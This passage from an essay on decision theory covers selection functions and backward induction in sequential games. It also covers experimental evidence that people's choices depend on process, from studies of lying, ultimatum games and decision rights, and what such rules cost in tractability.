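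Defenders of resolute choice often point out that it leaves the agent better off by the agent's own standards. Critics of preferences that violate independence argue similarly that these preferences can lead a myopic agent into bad sequences of choices. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) responds that such sequences don't show that a person is irrational if the person values a prospect in its own right, and not only for the outcomes it may produce. The parent values the toss in this way.

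### The product of selection functions

Hammond's theorem requires one agent's choices to be consistent across all possible trees. Escardó and Oliva require only that the moves satisfy every mover's rule, given how later movers will respond.

Take two movers with selection functions ε and δ that each return a single move in every context. The outcome function q gives the outcome of a move x followed by a move y. The second mover's reply to x is

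b(x) = δ(y ↦ q(x, y)),

where y ↦ q(x, y) is the function that sends each y to q(x, y). The first mover takes these replies into account and picks

a = ε(x ↦ q(x, b(x))).

The play is a followed by b(a). This operation is the *product of selection functions*, and with maximisers it is ordinary backward induction.

Suppose the first mover publicly backs candidate A or B, and the second mover then decides the winner. The second mover prefers A. The first wants to have backed the winner. Since the winner is whatever the second mover picks, q(x, y) = y, and the second mover's reply is A in both cases:

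| First mover backs | Second mover's reply | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A |
| B | A | A |

The first mover's context is therefore "always A". Its only fixed point is A, so the first mover backs A and A wins.

*Higher-order Games with Dependent Types* contains the general theorem for any finite number of moves. If each selection function attains the quantifier at its node, the product gives an *optimal* strategy, meaning that at every node, including those that play never reaches, the outcome that follows is the one the quantifier returns. The proof doesn't require the rules to be context-independent or closed, so the theorem applies to the fixed-point rule, the honest agent's rule and even the route-counting driver's rule, provided that each picks one move when several are acceptable.

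But this definition of optimality tests only outcomes. In the example, backing B also leads to a win for A, which is the outcome that the first mover's quantifier returns in the context "always A". A strategy of backing B therefore counts as optimal, although the first mover would regret it. The product excludes that strategy only because its moves come from ε itself. If we described the first mover by a quantifier and then used another selection function that attains it, we could get B, so for a rule that isn't closed, we have to start from the right selection function.

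### When several moves are acceptable

Now let the second mover be indifferent between the candidates. We need rules that return sets of moves, and the natural solution is a *subgame-perfect* play, in which every mover's choice is acceptable at every node, given the later replies. The second mover can break the tie differently after each first move, so there are four possible ways to reply:

| Reply if the first mover backs A | Reply if the first mover backs B | First mover accepts | Subgame-perfect plays |
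|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A then A |
| B | B | B | B then B |
| A | B | A and B | A then A; B then B |
| B | A | A and B, for lack of a fixed point | A then B; B then A |

With total rules, a finite game always has at least one such play, because we can pick any acceptable reply to each first move and then any acceptable first move. Matching pennies has no solution in pure strategies when the players move at the same time, but it has one when they take turns.

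Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2018), in *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions*, examine whether a set-valued product can find all these plays. Their product first merges the acceptable outcomes after each first move into one. With two candidates, A and B, the merging rule could be to always take the later in the alphabet. The first mover's context then becomes "always B", so the product has the first mover choose B and the second mover choose either candidate. It misses the play in which both choose A because the merging rule favours B.

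The product can fail to give the subgame-perfect plays even without process-sensitivity. Suppose a maximiser can take 0 or let an indifferent second player choose between 1 and −1. If we merge outcomes by taking the larger, the second option is valued at 1, so the product never includes the play in which the maximiser takes 0. But taking 0 is right if the second player would choose −1. Bolt and colleagues prove that the product gives exactly the subgame-perfect plays for every second mover and every outcome function only if the first mover's rule is constant, meaning that it accepts the same moves in every context.

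The product finds exactly the subgame-perfect plays under two conditions. First, the second mover's ties must never affect which moves the first mover accepts. Second, the first mover's rule must accept a move given the merged outcomes exactly when it would accept that move under some choice of acceptable replies. If only the second condition holds, the result is weaker. The product then returns every play whose first move is acceptable under some choice of acceptable replies, even if the second mover would reply differently. One rule that meets the second condition keeps the whole set of possible payoffs for each move and rejects a move only if its best payoff is below another move's worst. In the example with the maximiser, this rule accepts both moves.

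Alternatively, we can solve the game separately for each way of replying, as in the table, to avoid merging. This finds every subgame-perfect play whatever the rules are, but if the second mover has two acceptable replies after each of ten first moves, there are already 1,024 cases.

### Planning once and choosing in stages

Satisfying the rule at every node doesn't ensure the result that an agent would choose by comparing whole plans at the start. Suppose five roads lead to beach a and four lead to beach b. A driver who picks the most reachable beach and sees all nine roads goes to a. Now put the roads behind three junctions:

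| Junction | Roads lead to | Driver's choice there |
|---|---|---|
| North | a, a, a | a |
| Centre | a, b, b | b |
| South | a, b, b | b |

Working backwards, the driver finds that two of the three junctions lead to b, and so goes to b. Each choice follows the rule, but grouping the roads has changed the destination, much as redrawing districts can change the result of an election.

*Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* gives exact conditions under which backward induction finds the same plans as a single choice at the start. Two of them concern chance events. The other two require that removing rejected options from a menu never changes which of the others are acceptable, and that adding options never makes a rejected one acceptable. If we treat the roads as the options, the driver violates the second menu condition, because at the centre junction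 the road to *a* is unacceptable until the other roads are added to the menu. The wine rule violates both menu conditions, although it isn't process-sensitive.

Backward induction can find every acceptable plan even for an agent who doesn't rank all gambles. For example, suppose an agent rejects a gamble only when another pays at least as much in every state of the world and more in some. This agent leaves many gambles unranked but still satisfies all the conditions.

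Process-sensitive rules are safe when they give each complete path a fixed rank. Examples are the rules of the honest agent and of the judge who backs the winner, both of which can be represented by a ranking of move–outcome pairs. In a tree without chance nodes, backward induction with a safe rule finds the same best paths as a single choice among all paths. This also holds in a tree with chance nodes if the agent maximises the expected value of a number assigned to each path.

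We can also solve a problem backwards when a choice depends on what came before, since Escardó and Oliva allow the second mover's rule to differ after each first move. A parent who gives the treat to whoever won the toss needs to know only how the coin landed, so we can solve that parent's problem backwards. But a parent who wants to equalise the children's overall chances has to know, after heads, who would have got the treat after tails. That choice in turn depends on the choice after heads, so the parent has to settle both together before the toss.

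## Evidence that people's choices depend on process

Machina's parent and Sen's garden-party guest are imaginary. They make it plausible that people care how an outcome comes about, but they don't show how many people care, or how much money those people would give up for a process they prefer. Economists and psychologists have tested this by keeping the money on offer the same and changing how people get it.

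### Lying for money and taking it openly

For *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005), the economist Uri Gneezy paired students as senders and receivers, with 75 pairs in each of three treatments. Only the sender knew what options A and B paid. The sender told the receiver which option would earn the receiver more, truthfully or not, and the receiver then picked one. Option A always paid the receiver more and option B always paid the sender more, so the sender had a reason to recommend B. In a second experiment, other students chose openly between the same options, without any messages. The table gives payoffs in dollars, with the sender's or chooser's first:

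| Option A | Option B | Senders who lied to get B | Students who chose B openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 36% | 66% |
| 5, 15 | 6, 5 | 17% | 42% |
| 5, 15 | 15, 5 | 52% | 90% |

In the first experiment, 78% of receivers followed the message, and 82% of senders had expected them to. Gneezy therefore carried out the open choices only 80% of the time, which made choosing about as effective as lying. Because most senders expected receivers to follow the message, it is unlikely that most truthful senders were trying to trick a suspicious receiver into picking B.

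In each row, both groups faced nearly the same function from moves to pairs of payoffs. Yet in the first row, about 30% of people seem willing to take an extra dollar but not to lie for it. Like the honest agent, they follow a context-dependent rule, because swapping the outcomes of an open choice and a lie changes which outcome they accept.

The messages alone could not have shown this, because a true message leads a trusting receiver to the option that pays the receiver more, so an honest sender and a generous one would send the same message. In another experiment with senders and receivers, Sheremeta and Shields found that concern for other people's payoffs can explain some senders' honesty. But the people who chose openly in Gneezy's experiment could be generous too, and they still took option B much more often than the senders lied.

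The three rows also bear on how to model people who break a rule when it pays enough. The threshold agent described earlier considers the whole reward for wrongdoing, while a more plausible agent considers how much more wrongdoing pays than honesty. Gneezy favours the second view, but we can't tell from his data which is right, because the truth always paid the sender 5 dollars, so the reward and the gain rose together. Neither rule is enough by itself, however. In the first two rows, a lie brings the sender the same 6 dollars, a gain of 1, but lying falls from 36% to 17% when it costs the receiver 10 dollars instead of 1.

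That fall could occur even if people don't find a harmful lie more dishonest. Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik pointed out in 2009 that there may be just two kinds of people, those who never lie and those who lie whenever they prefer the result. The ratio of liars to people who would choose B openly would then be the same in every row. The ratios are 55%, 40% and 58%, and Hurkens and Kartik could not reject this simpler explanation.

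### Reports that nobody can check

A lie can also earn money without misleading another participant. In a typical experiment, people roll a die in private and receive more for reporting a higher number. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants. On average, people took only about a quarter of what they could have gained by lying. For example, if each report pays its number in dollars, honest reporting earns $3.50 on average and always reporting a six earns $6, so people who took a quarter of the possible gain would average about $4.10.

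The function from reports to money doesn't depend on the roll, so a rule that uses only this function must treat a person who rolled a 2 exactly like one who rolled a 5. A rule that describes honest people must also use the roll, because it determines the one report they consider permissible. This rule slightly extends the honest agent's rule by letting the list of permissible moves vary with the roll.

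People might report honestly because they want to look honest rather than because they dislike lying. If so, they may be choosing the outcome they like best, once the outcome includes what others think of them. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond ran new experiments to separate these explanations and concluded that both motives matter. People lied less when the experimenters could find out the true number. When nobody could find out, some people lied without claiming the top prize, which makes sense if they wanted more money but didn't want to arouse suspicion.

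Abeler, Becker and Falk reduced the role of reputation by telephoning a representative sample of Germans at home. Participants tossed a coin that the caller could not see and had a strong financial incentive to misreport the result. Their reports were nevertheless close to what honest reporting would produce. A reported win is weak evidence about whether someone lied, since an honest person wins half the time. Even if every loser lied, half of those who claimed to have won would be telling the truth, whereas only one in six would be if everyone claimed to have rolled a six on a die.

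Participants may also have told the truth because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Anonymity doesn't fully rule this out, because someone can want to be a good participant even if nobody will know. But such a person still gives up money to avoid making a false report, so their choice depends on process even if their motive for honesty is different.

### One offer and four alternatives

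In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a division of some money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) used a version with 10 points and at most two possible offers. One offer always gave the proposer 8 points and the responder 2, while the other varied across four treatments. Each of the 45 responders took part in all four treatments and decided in advance how to answer each offer.

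| Other offer available (proposer–responder) | Responders who rejected 8–2 | Share | Proposer's average payoff from offering 8–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 20 | 44% | 4.4 |
| 2–8 | 12 | 27% | 5.9 |
| None | 8 | 18% | 6.6 |
| 10–0 | 4 | 9% | 7.3 |

At least 16 people must have rejected 8–2 when the proposer could have offered an equal split but accepted it when the only alternative was to offer nothing. The last column shows that when 5–5 is possible, a selfish proposer earns less on average by offering 8–2 than the 5 points they would get from an equal split that the responder accepts.

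The best-known economic theory of dislike for unequal payoffs cannot explain the differences between the rows. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model, someone who has less than another person loses α units of utility per unit of the gap. Accepting 8–2 is then worth 2 − 6α and rejecting it is worth 0, so the responder rejects if α is above 1/3. This condition does not depend on the alternative offer, so the theory predicts the same rejection rate in all four treatments.

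A more flexible ranking of payoffs would not help, and neither would any quantifier or selection function that takes only the responder's own context as its input. Once the proposer has offered 8–2, the responder faces the same function in every treatment:

p(accept) = (8, 2) and p(reject) = (0, 0).

A rule whose only input is p must give the same answer in all four treatments, even if it is context-dependent and not closed. Including the move in the outcome doesn't change this, because "accept and get 2" is the same move–outcome pair in every treatment. Including the whole context was enough to turn every total rule into maximisation, but it makes no difference here because the contexts are also identical.

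This limit is more serious than any in the earlier examples. In a higher-order game, we could still give the responder a different selection function in each treatment. But Hedges and colleagues wanted to describe the players once and then vary the rules of the game, and here changing the proposer's options would force us to change the responder too. To keep one rule for the responder, we have to give that rule more information. It could take the outcome function for the whole game together with the proposer's actual move. Alternatively, the outcome could record what the proposer turned down, so that accepting leads to "2 points when an equal split was possible". This resembles Suzumura and Xu's pairs of an outcome and an opportunity set, but here the opportunities are the proposer's.

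Some other explanations are easier to set aside here than in the lying experiments. The responder knows the payoffs from both answers, so a mistaken belief about them is unlikely. A wish to look tough gives the same reason to reject 8–2 in every row. Experimenter demand is harder to exclude, because each responder saw all four treatments and may have guessed that the alternatives were supposed to matter. Rejecting the offer meant giving up 2 points, but that is a small loss for someone who wants to give the expected answer. Other research groups have also found that rejections depend on what else a proposer could have offered, especially on whether an equal split was available.

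Payoffs still matter. Eight responders rejected 8–2 even when the proposer had no alternative, so the offer could not have reflected the proposer's intentions. Falk and colleagues concluded that a theory needs to include people's concern for both intentions and how payoffs are distributed.

### Offers from a person or from chance

If people reject an offer because of what it reveals about the proposer, they should mind a bad offer less when nobody chose it. Sally Blount tested this in 1995 with ultimatum games over 10 dollars. She told some responders that the other player would choose the division, others that a neutral third party would, and others that chance would. The smallest amount they would accept averaged 2.91 dollars when the other player chose, 2.08 when the third party chose, and 1.20 when the division was left to chance.

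Blount's result shows that the responder's rule must take into account who or what chose the division, as well as which other divisions were possible. The same divisions of the 10 dollars were available whoever or whatever chose among them, and each answer had the same effect on the payoffs. Similarly, the rule for Sen's chooser-dependent guest must take into account whether the guest or the host picked the chair.

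Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) extended the comparison to rewards as well as punishments. In their experiment, a first player could give points to a second player or take points from them, and the second could then pay to reward or punish the first. The first player chose the move in one treatment, and dice determined it in the other. With dice, 30% of second players never rewarded or punished the first player, compared with none when the first player chose. The first player's points were still at stake when dice were used, so the second player had the same opportunity to make the payoffs more equal. The weaker response to the dice suggests that people also respond to intentions.

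Responders who are told that a lottery made an offer may not believe it. Harvey, Nickerson and Wozniak (2023), in *When Fairness Matters*, avoided this problem with an ultimatum game in which some offers were deliberate and others really did come from a lottery. Responders rejected unequal offers more often than equal ones in every condition, including the lottery. This supports the earlier conclusion that people object to unequal payoffs as well as to unfair treatment.

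Past messages can matter in the same way. In the experiment in Brandts and Charness's *Truth or Consequences* (2003), one player told the other which move they would make, and then both players chose at the same time. The receiver of the message could then pay to punish or reward the sender. When the sender's move was unfavourable to the receiver, receivers punished the sender more than twice as often if the sender had lied about it. The sender's move and the receiver's options were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the earlier message.

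The two kinds of result require different extensions of the theory. Escardó and Oliva already allow the rule at a later node to depend on earlier moves, which covers a false message. In the four ultimatum games, however, the earlier move is always 8–2, and only the move that the proposer did not make differs. The responder's rule therefore has to depend on branches of the tree that the play never reaches.

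### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

*Psychological game theory* explains many of these results through what people believe about each other. In an ordinary game, a player's payoff depends only on what everyone does. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti proposed in 1989 that payoffs could also depend on beliefs, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. A gift, for example, may please someone more if they weren't expecting it, so the giver has to think about what the recipient expects. In equilibrium, each player does as well as possible given their beliefs, and the beliefs are correct.

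Matthew Rabin used this idea in 1993 to model people who want to be kind to those who are kind to them and unkind to those who are not. He measures how kind an action is by comparing what it gives the other person with what else it could have given them:

kindness = (payoff given − reference payoff) / (highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff).

The reference payoff is halfway between the highest and lowest payoffs the other person could get from an efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. If the other person's payoff could not have been different, kindness is zero.

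Rabin's theory concerns simultaneous games, but we can apply his measure to the four ultimatum games if we assume the proposer expected the responder to accept any offer. When the alternative is 5–5, the reference payoff is 3.5 and the kindness of offering 8–2 is (2 − 3.5)/(5 − 2) = −1/2. The kindness is also −1/2 when the alternative is 2–8, 0 when there is no alternative, and +1/2 when the alternative is 10–0. These numbers depend on the proposer's expectations, because a proposer who knew that the responder would reject 8–2 would be choosing to leave both of them with nothing, which is less kind.

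In Rabin's model, a player's utility is

value of own payoff + (other person's kindness) × (1 + own kindness).

Suppose each point is worth m to the responder, and let k be the proposer's kindness. The responder's kindness is 0 if they accept 8–2, because accepting gives the proposer the only efficient payoff still possible, and −1 if they reject it. Accepting is therefore worth 2m + k and rejecting is worth 0. If k is −1/2, the responder rejects the offer when m is below 1/4. If k is 0 or more, the responder always accepts.

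This calculation correctly predicts that people reject 8–2 more often when the proposer could have been more generous. But it predicts no rejections in the last two rows of the table, where 18% and 9% of responders rejected the offer. It also rates 8–2 as equally unkind whether the alternative was 5–5 or 2–8, though responders rejected it much more often when the alternative was 5–5. Measuring unkindness in points, without dividing by the range, makes the prediction less accurate. The offer then falls short of the reference by 1.5 points when 5–5 is possible and by 3 when 2–8 is possible, so responders should reject it more often when the alternative is 2–8. They probably rejected it less often because choosing 2–8 would have left the proposer with only 2 points, and few people would call a proposer mean for avoiding that.

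Beliefs can explain honesty too. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013) argue in *Deception* that *simple guilt*, a dislike of giving another person less than that person expected, can account for Gneezy's results. This fits the fact that some lies, such as bluffs in poker, don't bother people, since a bluff doesn't disappoint a player who expects bluffs.

Guilt could produce Gneezy's pattern. Suppose the sender believes that the receiver expects 10 dollars, a number chosen for illustration, and feels guilt equivalent to losing g dollars for each dollar the receiver falls short of that. In the first treatment, the receiver ends up 4 dollars short if the sender tells the truth and 5 short if the sender lies. Lying gains the sender 1 dollar, so the sender lies if g < 1. In the second, lying again gains the sender 1 dollar, but the truth leaves the receiver no shortfall and a lie leaves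 them 5 dollars short, so the sender lies only if 5g < 1, or g < 0.2. In the third, the shortfalls are the same as in the second, but lying gains the sender 10 dollars, so the sender lies if g < 2. Lying should therefore be rarest in the second treatment and most common in the third, as Gneezy found. Someone who receives no message may expect less, which would explain why students took the money more readily when they could choose openly.

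An experiment by Christoph Vanberg (2008) suggests that guilt about disappointing others is not the whole explanation. After players had made promises, he gave some of them a new partner, who might have received a promise from someone else. New partners who had received a promise expected more, but players did not treat them much better than new partners who had not. Players kept their own promises more often than they met expectations that someone else had created. This favours the view that people care about breaking their word, and not only about disappointing others. Guilt is also an unlikely explanation for honest reports of a coin toss, because a false report would not obviously disappoint anyone.

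### Keeping control of a decision

People may also want to make a decision themselves, even if someone else would choose just as well for them. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured this preference in Zurich, mainly with students. They ran three sessions in 2011, with 104 participants in total, and two in 2012, with 68 in total.

A "principal" started with the right to run a project and could delegate it to an "agent". Whoever had the right chose between two versions of the project, one of which usually paid the principal more and the other the agent. They also chose and paid for an effort level, which was the percentage chance of success. The principal named the lowest effort from the agent that would be enough to delegate, without seeing the effort level the agent had already chosen.

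This minimum reveals the point at which the principal finds keeping and delegating equally good. In one game, success paid the principal 220 points under the principal's preferred version and 190 under the agent's, and failure paid 100. Effort E cost E²/100 points. If the principal cares only about their own average payoff, then

keeping the right yields 100 + 1.2E − E²/100, which is largest at E = 60, where it equals 136;

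delegating to an agent with effort e yields 100 + 0.9e, which equals 136 at e = 40.

The principal should therefore set the minimum at 40. This holds whatever the principal believes about the agent, because the minimum affects only whether the principal delegates, not how hard the agent works. A principal who sets it at 60 instead delegates only for an average payoff of at least 154, and so behaves as if control were worth 18 points.

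Real principals may dislike risk or care about the agent's payoff, so Bartling and colleagues did not rely on this calculation. In the second part of the experiment, they turned each principal's choices into two lotteries. One showed what both people would get if the principal kept the right, and the other showed what they would get if an agent who chose exactly the minimum effort had it. They presented the lotteries in random order, without mentioning the project or where the lotteries came from, and asked each principal for the smallest sure payment they would take instead of each lottery. A principal who cared only about payoffs should have valued both lotteries equally. On average, principals valued the delegation lottery 16.7% more, a difference they had been willing to give up to keep control.

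Someone with such a preference may prefer keeping the decision right and getting a lottery worth 100 to delegating and getting one worth 110. If the lotteries are swapped, the same person keeps the right and gets the one worth 110, so the accepted outcome changes although the image does not. If both moves lead to the same lottery, the person accepts only keeping the right. The rule is therefore context-dependent and not closed. However, Bartling and colleagues inferred the preference from separate valuations and did not offer principals these exact choices. A ranking of move–outcome pairs can represent the preference by adding a bonus to whatever the person gets while in control. Bartling and colleagues' model does much the same, with a utility that depends on both people's payoffs and on who has the decision right.

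They had expected control to be worth more when the two people's interests conflicted, but it was worth more when those interests were better aligned. This makes resentment of a selfish agent an unlikely explanation. The value of control also rose with the stakes, which would not happen if people attached a small fixed value to being in charge.

Principals might also have systematically made the mistake of demanding the effort that they would have put in themselves. For a principal who maximises the average payoff, this would create an apparent control premium of 64 points in the game where both people's interests coincide, so it could explain part of the premium's rise with alignment. But in two of the five games with lower stakes, the correct minimum equals the principal's own best effort, so the mistake would create no premium, and Bartling and colleagues found a premium in all ten games.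 They also measured how much participants disliked losses and how far they overestimated their control over chance events, since either tendency might produce a similar result.

At least one other experiment has replicated the finding. FORRT's *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a study by Buffat and colleagues (2023), who confirmed the results for individuals "with remarkable accuracy". They also gave the decision right to teams. Teams that reached decisions smoothly valued it much less than individuals did, often close to not at all, while teams that argued over their decisions valued it very highly.

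## What process-sensitivity costs in tractability

The experiments on lying, bargaining and control suggest that many people care about process. An economist modeling them therefore has far more rules to choose from. This makes it easier to find a rule that fits someone's choices, so a good fit is weaker evidence that the rule is right. We can measure the loss of tractability by counting the rules and the observations needed to tell them apart.

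### Counting the rules

Suppose an agent has three moves, 1, 2 and 3, and there are three possible outcomes, a, b and c. Each move can lead to any outcome, so there are 3³ = 27 contexts. In three of them, all the moves have the same outcome. In 18, exactly two outcomes are reachable, because there are three ways to pick the two outcomes and 2³ − 2 = 6 ways to assign them to the moves so that both occur. In the other six, every move has a different outcome.

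If we count only total selection functions, the numbers are:

| Rules | Number |
|---|---|
| Maximise a ranking of outcomes | 13 |
| Closed and context-independent | 189 |
| Maximise a ranking of move–outcome pairs | At most 7,087,261 |
| Closed | About 4.6 × 10¹³ |
| All total rules | About 6.6 × 10²² |

The last row is the easiest to derive. In each context, a total rule accepts one of the seven non-empty sets of moves, independently of what it accepts in the others, so there are 7²⁷ total rules.

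A closed rule accepts or rejects moves with the same outcome together, so in each context it selects a non-empty set of reachable outcomes. There is one such set when one outcome is reachable, three when two are reachable and seven when all three are. Multiplying over the 27 contexts gives 3¹⁸ × 7⁶ closed rules. If a closed rule is also context-independent, it must select the same set in all contexts with the same image. Three images have two outcomes and one has three, which leaves 3³ × 7 = 189 rules.

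To count rankings that allow ties, we choose which items share the top place and then rank the rest. If T(n) is the number of rankings of n items and T(0) = 1, then

T(n) = sum over k from 1 to n of C(n, k) × T(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This gives T(1) = 1, T(2) = 3 and T(3) = 3 × 3 + 3 × 1 + 1 = 13. The 13 rankings of outcomes produce 13 different rules, because the contexts with two reachable outcomes reveal how the agent ranks them.

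The nine move–outcome pairs have T(9) = 7,087,261 possible rankings. Here that is only an upper limit on the number of rules, because different rankings can produce the same choices. For example, the pairs (1, a) and (1, b) never occur in the same context, so swapping them when they are next to each other in a ranking doesn't change any choice.

The 13 maximisers of a ranking of outcomes are among the 189 closed and context-independent rules. The rules that maximise a ranking of pairs also include the 13, but no other closed rule. To see why, suppose a closed and total rule maximises a ranking of pairs. When every move leads to a, the agent accepts at least one move because the rule is total, and therefore all three because it is closed. So (1, a), (2, a) and (3, a) must rank equally, and the same holds for b and c. The ranking therefore depends only on the outcome.

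An economist who ranks outcomes together with the moves that lead to them therefore has at most seven million rules, or about one in 10¹⁶ of the total. The gap widens quickly as problems grow. With four moves and four outcomes, there are 75 rankings of outcomes, but the total number of rules has 302 digits.

### Learning a rule from choices

Suppose an economist can see every move that an agent accepts in a context, and wants to learn the agent's whole rule. With n moves and m outcomes, there are mⁿ contexts but at most 2ᵐ − 1 images. For ten moves and five outcomes, the number of contexts the economist has to observe depends on what they assume:

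| Assumption about the rule | Contexts needed |
|---|---|
| It is closed and context-independent | 31 |
| Renaming the moves only renames the accepted moves | 1,001 |
| None | 9,765,625 |

The middle row covers rules such as "most reachable outcome", which depend only on how many moves lead to each outcome. There are C(14, 4) = 1,001 ways to divide ten moves among five outcomes. Without any assumption, an economist observing one context a minute, day and night, would need more than 18 years to cover every context.

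The same freedom makes a theory of choice harder to test. Economists usually test whether someone has stable preferences by comparing their choices from different menus. This is how we showed that the diner who orders the second most expensive wine isn't following a fixed ranking of prices. But if a person's rule may vary freely with the context, choices from two menus can't conflict, because each menu is a different context.

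If a person's choice criterion can vary freely with the context, we can refute the hypothesis that they follow such a criterion only when a context is repeated and we know every option they would accept in it. Someone who takes an apple on Monday and a banana on Tuesday from the same basket may be happy with either, so those two choices alone don't refute the hypothesis.

A small test shows how much each assumption excludes. Suppose we observe an agent in three contexts:

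| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First context | a | b | c |
| Second context | b | a | c |
| Third context | a | b | b |

The agent can accept any of seven sets of moves in each context, so there are 7³ = 343 possible records. We can count how many of them fit each hypothesis:

| Hypothesis | Records that fit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows some total rule | 343 | 100% |
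| It maximises a ranking of move–outcome pairs | 175 | 51% |
| Its rule is closed | 147 | 43% |
| Its rule is closed and context-independent | 21 | 6% |
| It maximises a ranking of outcomes | 9 | 3% |

A closed rule has seven possible answers in each of the first two contexts and three in the last, which gives 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 possible records. If the rule is also context-independent, it must accept the same outcomes in the first two contexts, which leaves 7 × 3 = 21. If it also follows a ranking of outcomes, its answer in the second context restricts its answer in the last. An agent that accepts only c when all three outcomes are reachable could rank a and b in any of three ways, but each of the other six answers determines how it ranks them, so 3 + 6 = 9 records fit.

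A ranking of pairs is much harder to refute. The first and third contexts both contain (1, a) and (2, b), so the agent must rank these two pairs consistently across both contexts. Of the 49 combinations of answers, 25 meet this condition. The second context shares only (3, c) with the first and nothing with the third, so all seven answers there remain possible.

An agent who accepted sets of moves at random would fit a ranking of outcomes 3% of the time, so when an agent's choices do fit one, that is some evidence that the agent has such a ranking. But every record of choices fits the hypothesis that the agent follows some total rule, so fitting it is no evidence for it. Similarly, Gneezy's comparison of lies with open choices could refute the view that only payoffs matter, but no such comparison could refute the view that people follow some rule.

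### Simplifications that stop working

When an agent cares only about outcomes, we can often simplify a problem before solving it. Process-sensitive rules can rule out several of these simplifications:

| Simplification | Example of a rule for which it fails |
|---|---|
| Delete a move if another has the same outcome | Choose the bottle closest to the average price of all the bottles |
| Treat moves with the same outcome as one move | Vote for the winner |
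| Replace the context with the set of reachable outcomes | Take the cheapest flight that isn't in the morning |
| Value a lottery by averaging the values of its outcomes | Toss a coin between two equally deserving children |

Suppose a diner wants the wine whose price is closest to the average. A restaurant has three wines at 20 euros, one at 45 and one at 55. The average is 32 euros, so the diner orders a 20-euro wine, which is 12 euros away from it, rather than the 45-euro wine, which is 13 away. An economist who assumes that duplicates don't matter might delete two of the 20-euro wines from the model. The average then rises to 40 euros, and the model wrongly predicts that the diner will order the 45-euro wine.

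Deleting repeated prices doesn't change what someone who wants the cheapest wine will pay, and it can save a lot of work. If 200 flights have only 30 different fares, an economist needs just those 30 numbers to predict what a traveller who wants the lowest fare will pay. If the traveller instead wants a fare close to the average of all the flights, the economist also has to know how many flights have each fare.

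### Solving games by enumeration

We can still solve any finite game by checking every profile. Hedges and colleagues did this for the judges with a prototype program in the programming language Haskell. For each profile, such a program computes every player's unilateral context and checks whether the player's selection function accepts their move.

The amount of computation grows with the number of profiles. With two candidates, three judges have eight possible profiles, 21 judges have 2,097,152, and 41 judges have about 2.2 trillion. The program can reuse contexts, because a player's unilateral context doesn't depend on the player's own move. For three judges, it needs 12 contexts instead of 24.

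Enumeration is hard even without process-sensitivity. An ordinary payoff table also has a row for every profile, so checking 41 maximisers this way would be just as hard. A process-sensitive rule can also be simple, as with the fixed-point rule, which needs only one comparison per move. But a rule that follows no pattern has to be stored as a table, and with five outcomes that table has nearly ten million rows for ten moves and about 95 trillion for 20.

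Maximisers have an advantage when we can avoid enumeration. For example, if a payoff varies smoothly with a number that the player chooses, we can look for the maximum with calculus instead of trying every number. Hedges and colleagues acknowledge that economists prefer utility functions partly because such methods are readily available.

Hedges and colleagues quote a textbook on knowledge representation, which warns that a language as expressive as English would make reasoning very difficult. They nevertheless hypothesize that higher-order rules make game theory more expressive "while not sacrificing reasoning possibilities", though they know that this would be unusual.

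Their hypothesis is plausible if reasoning means finding the equilibria of a finite game once the modeller has written down every player's rule. Their program finds them as easily for judges who back the winner as for judges who have a favourite. A computer can also convert the players' rules into payoffs.

Process-sensitivity makes it harder to draw conclusions about players whose rules we only partly know. With three moves and three outcomes, there are 27 contexts, and outcomes a and b are both reachable in 12 of them. Suppose we see an agent accept a and reject b in one of these 12. If the agent maximises a ranking of outcomes, it will also reject b in the other 11. If we know only that the agent follows some total rule, we have learned nothing about those 11.

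An economist can recover some of this predictive power by specifying a single rule, such as the fixed-point rule. A less drastic solution is to allow a family of rules but limit how process can affect them.

### Weights that depend on how others behave

Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, a working paper that they published in revised form in 2007, let process affect how much a player cares about other people's payoffs. Segal and Sobel (2008), in *A Characterization of Intrinsic Reciprocity*, write the general form as

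Vᵢ(s) = uᵢ(s) + sum over the other players j of aᵢⱼuⱼ(s).

Here s is player i's strategy, and uᵢ and uⱼ are the payoffs of i and j when the others play as i expects. The weight aᵢⱼ that i puts on j's payoff is positive if i is willing to sacrifice to help j and negative if i is willing to sacrifice to hurt j. The weights can depend on how i expects everyone to play, but they stay fixed when i compares strategies against that expectation.

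In the two-player version, each player's ranking of their own strategies must be continuous and satisfy independence. When two strategies give the other player the same payoff, the player must prefer the one that is better for themselves. So two strategies with the same payoffs for both players are equally good. If we treat the pair of payoffs as the outcome, the player's rule is therefore closed for any given expectation about the other player.

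Segal and Sobel then apply a theorem about societies. John Harsanyi proved that if a society is indifferent between two policies whenever all its members are, and everyone's preferences satisfy expected utility theory, then the society's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Segal and Sobel replace the society's preferences with one player's ranking of strategies, and the members' utilities with the two players' payoffs.

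In each of the four ultimatum games that Falk and colleagues ran, the formula has one unknown, the weight a that the responder puts on the proposer's payoff. With payoffs in points, a responder gets 2 + 8a from accepting 8–2 and 0 from rejecting it, so rejecting makes sense only if a is −1/4 or lower. On this account, the proposer's available alternatives changed how many responders had a weight that low.

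So far the formula only redescribes the results, because we can choose a different weight for each game. But it makes a prediction if we add a third answer that halves both payoffs, so that the proposer gets 4 points and the responder gets 1. This answer is worth 1 + 4a, exactly halfway between the values of accepting and rejecting, so it can't be better than both, whatever the weight is. A responder who strictly preferred it to both would refute the formula, though an unrestricted rule could select only this answer.

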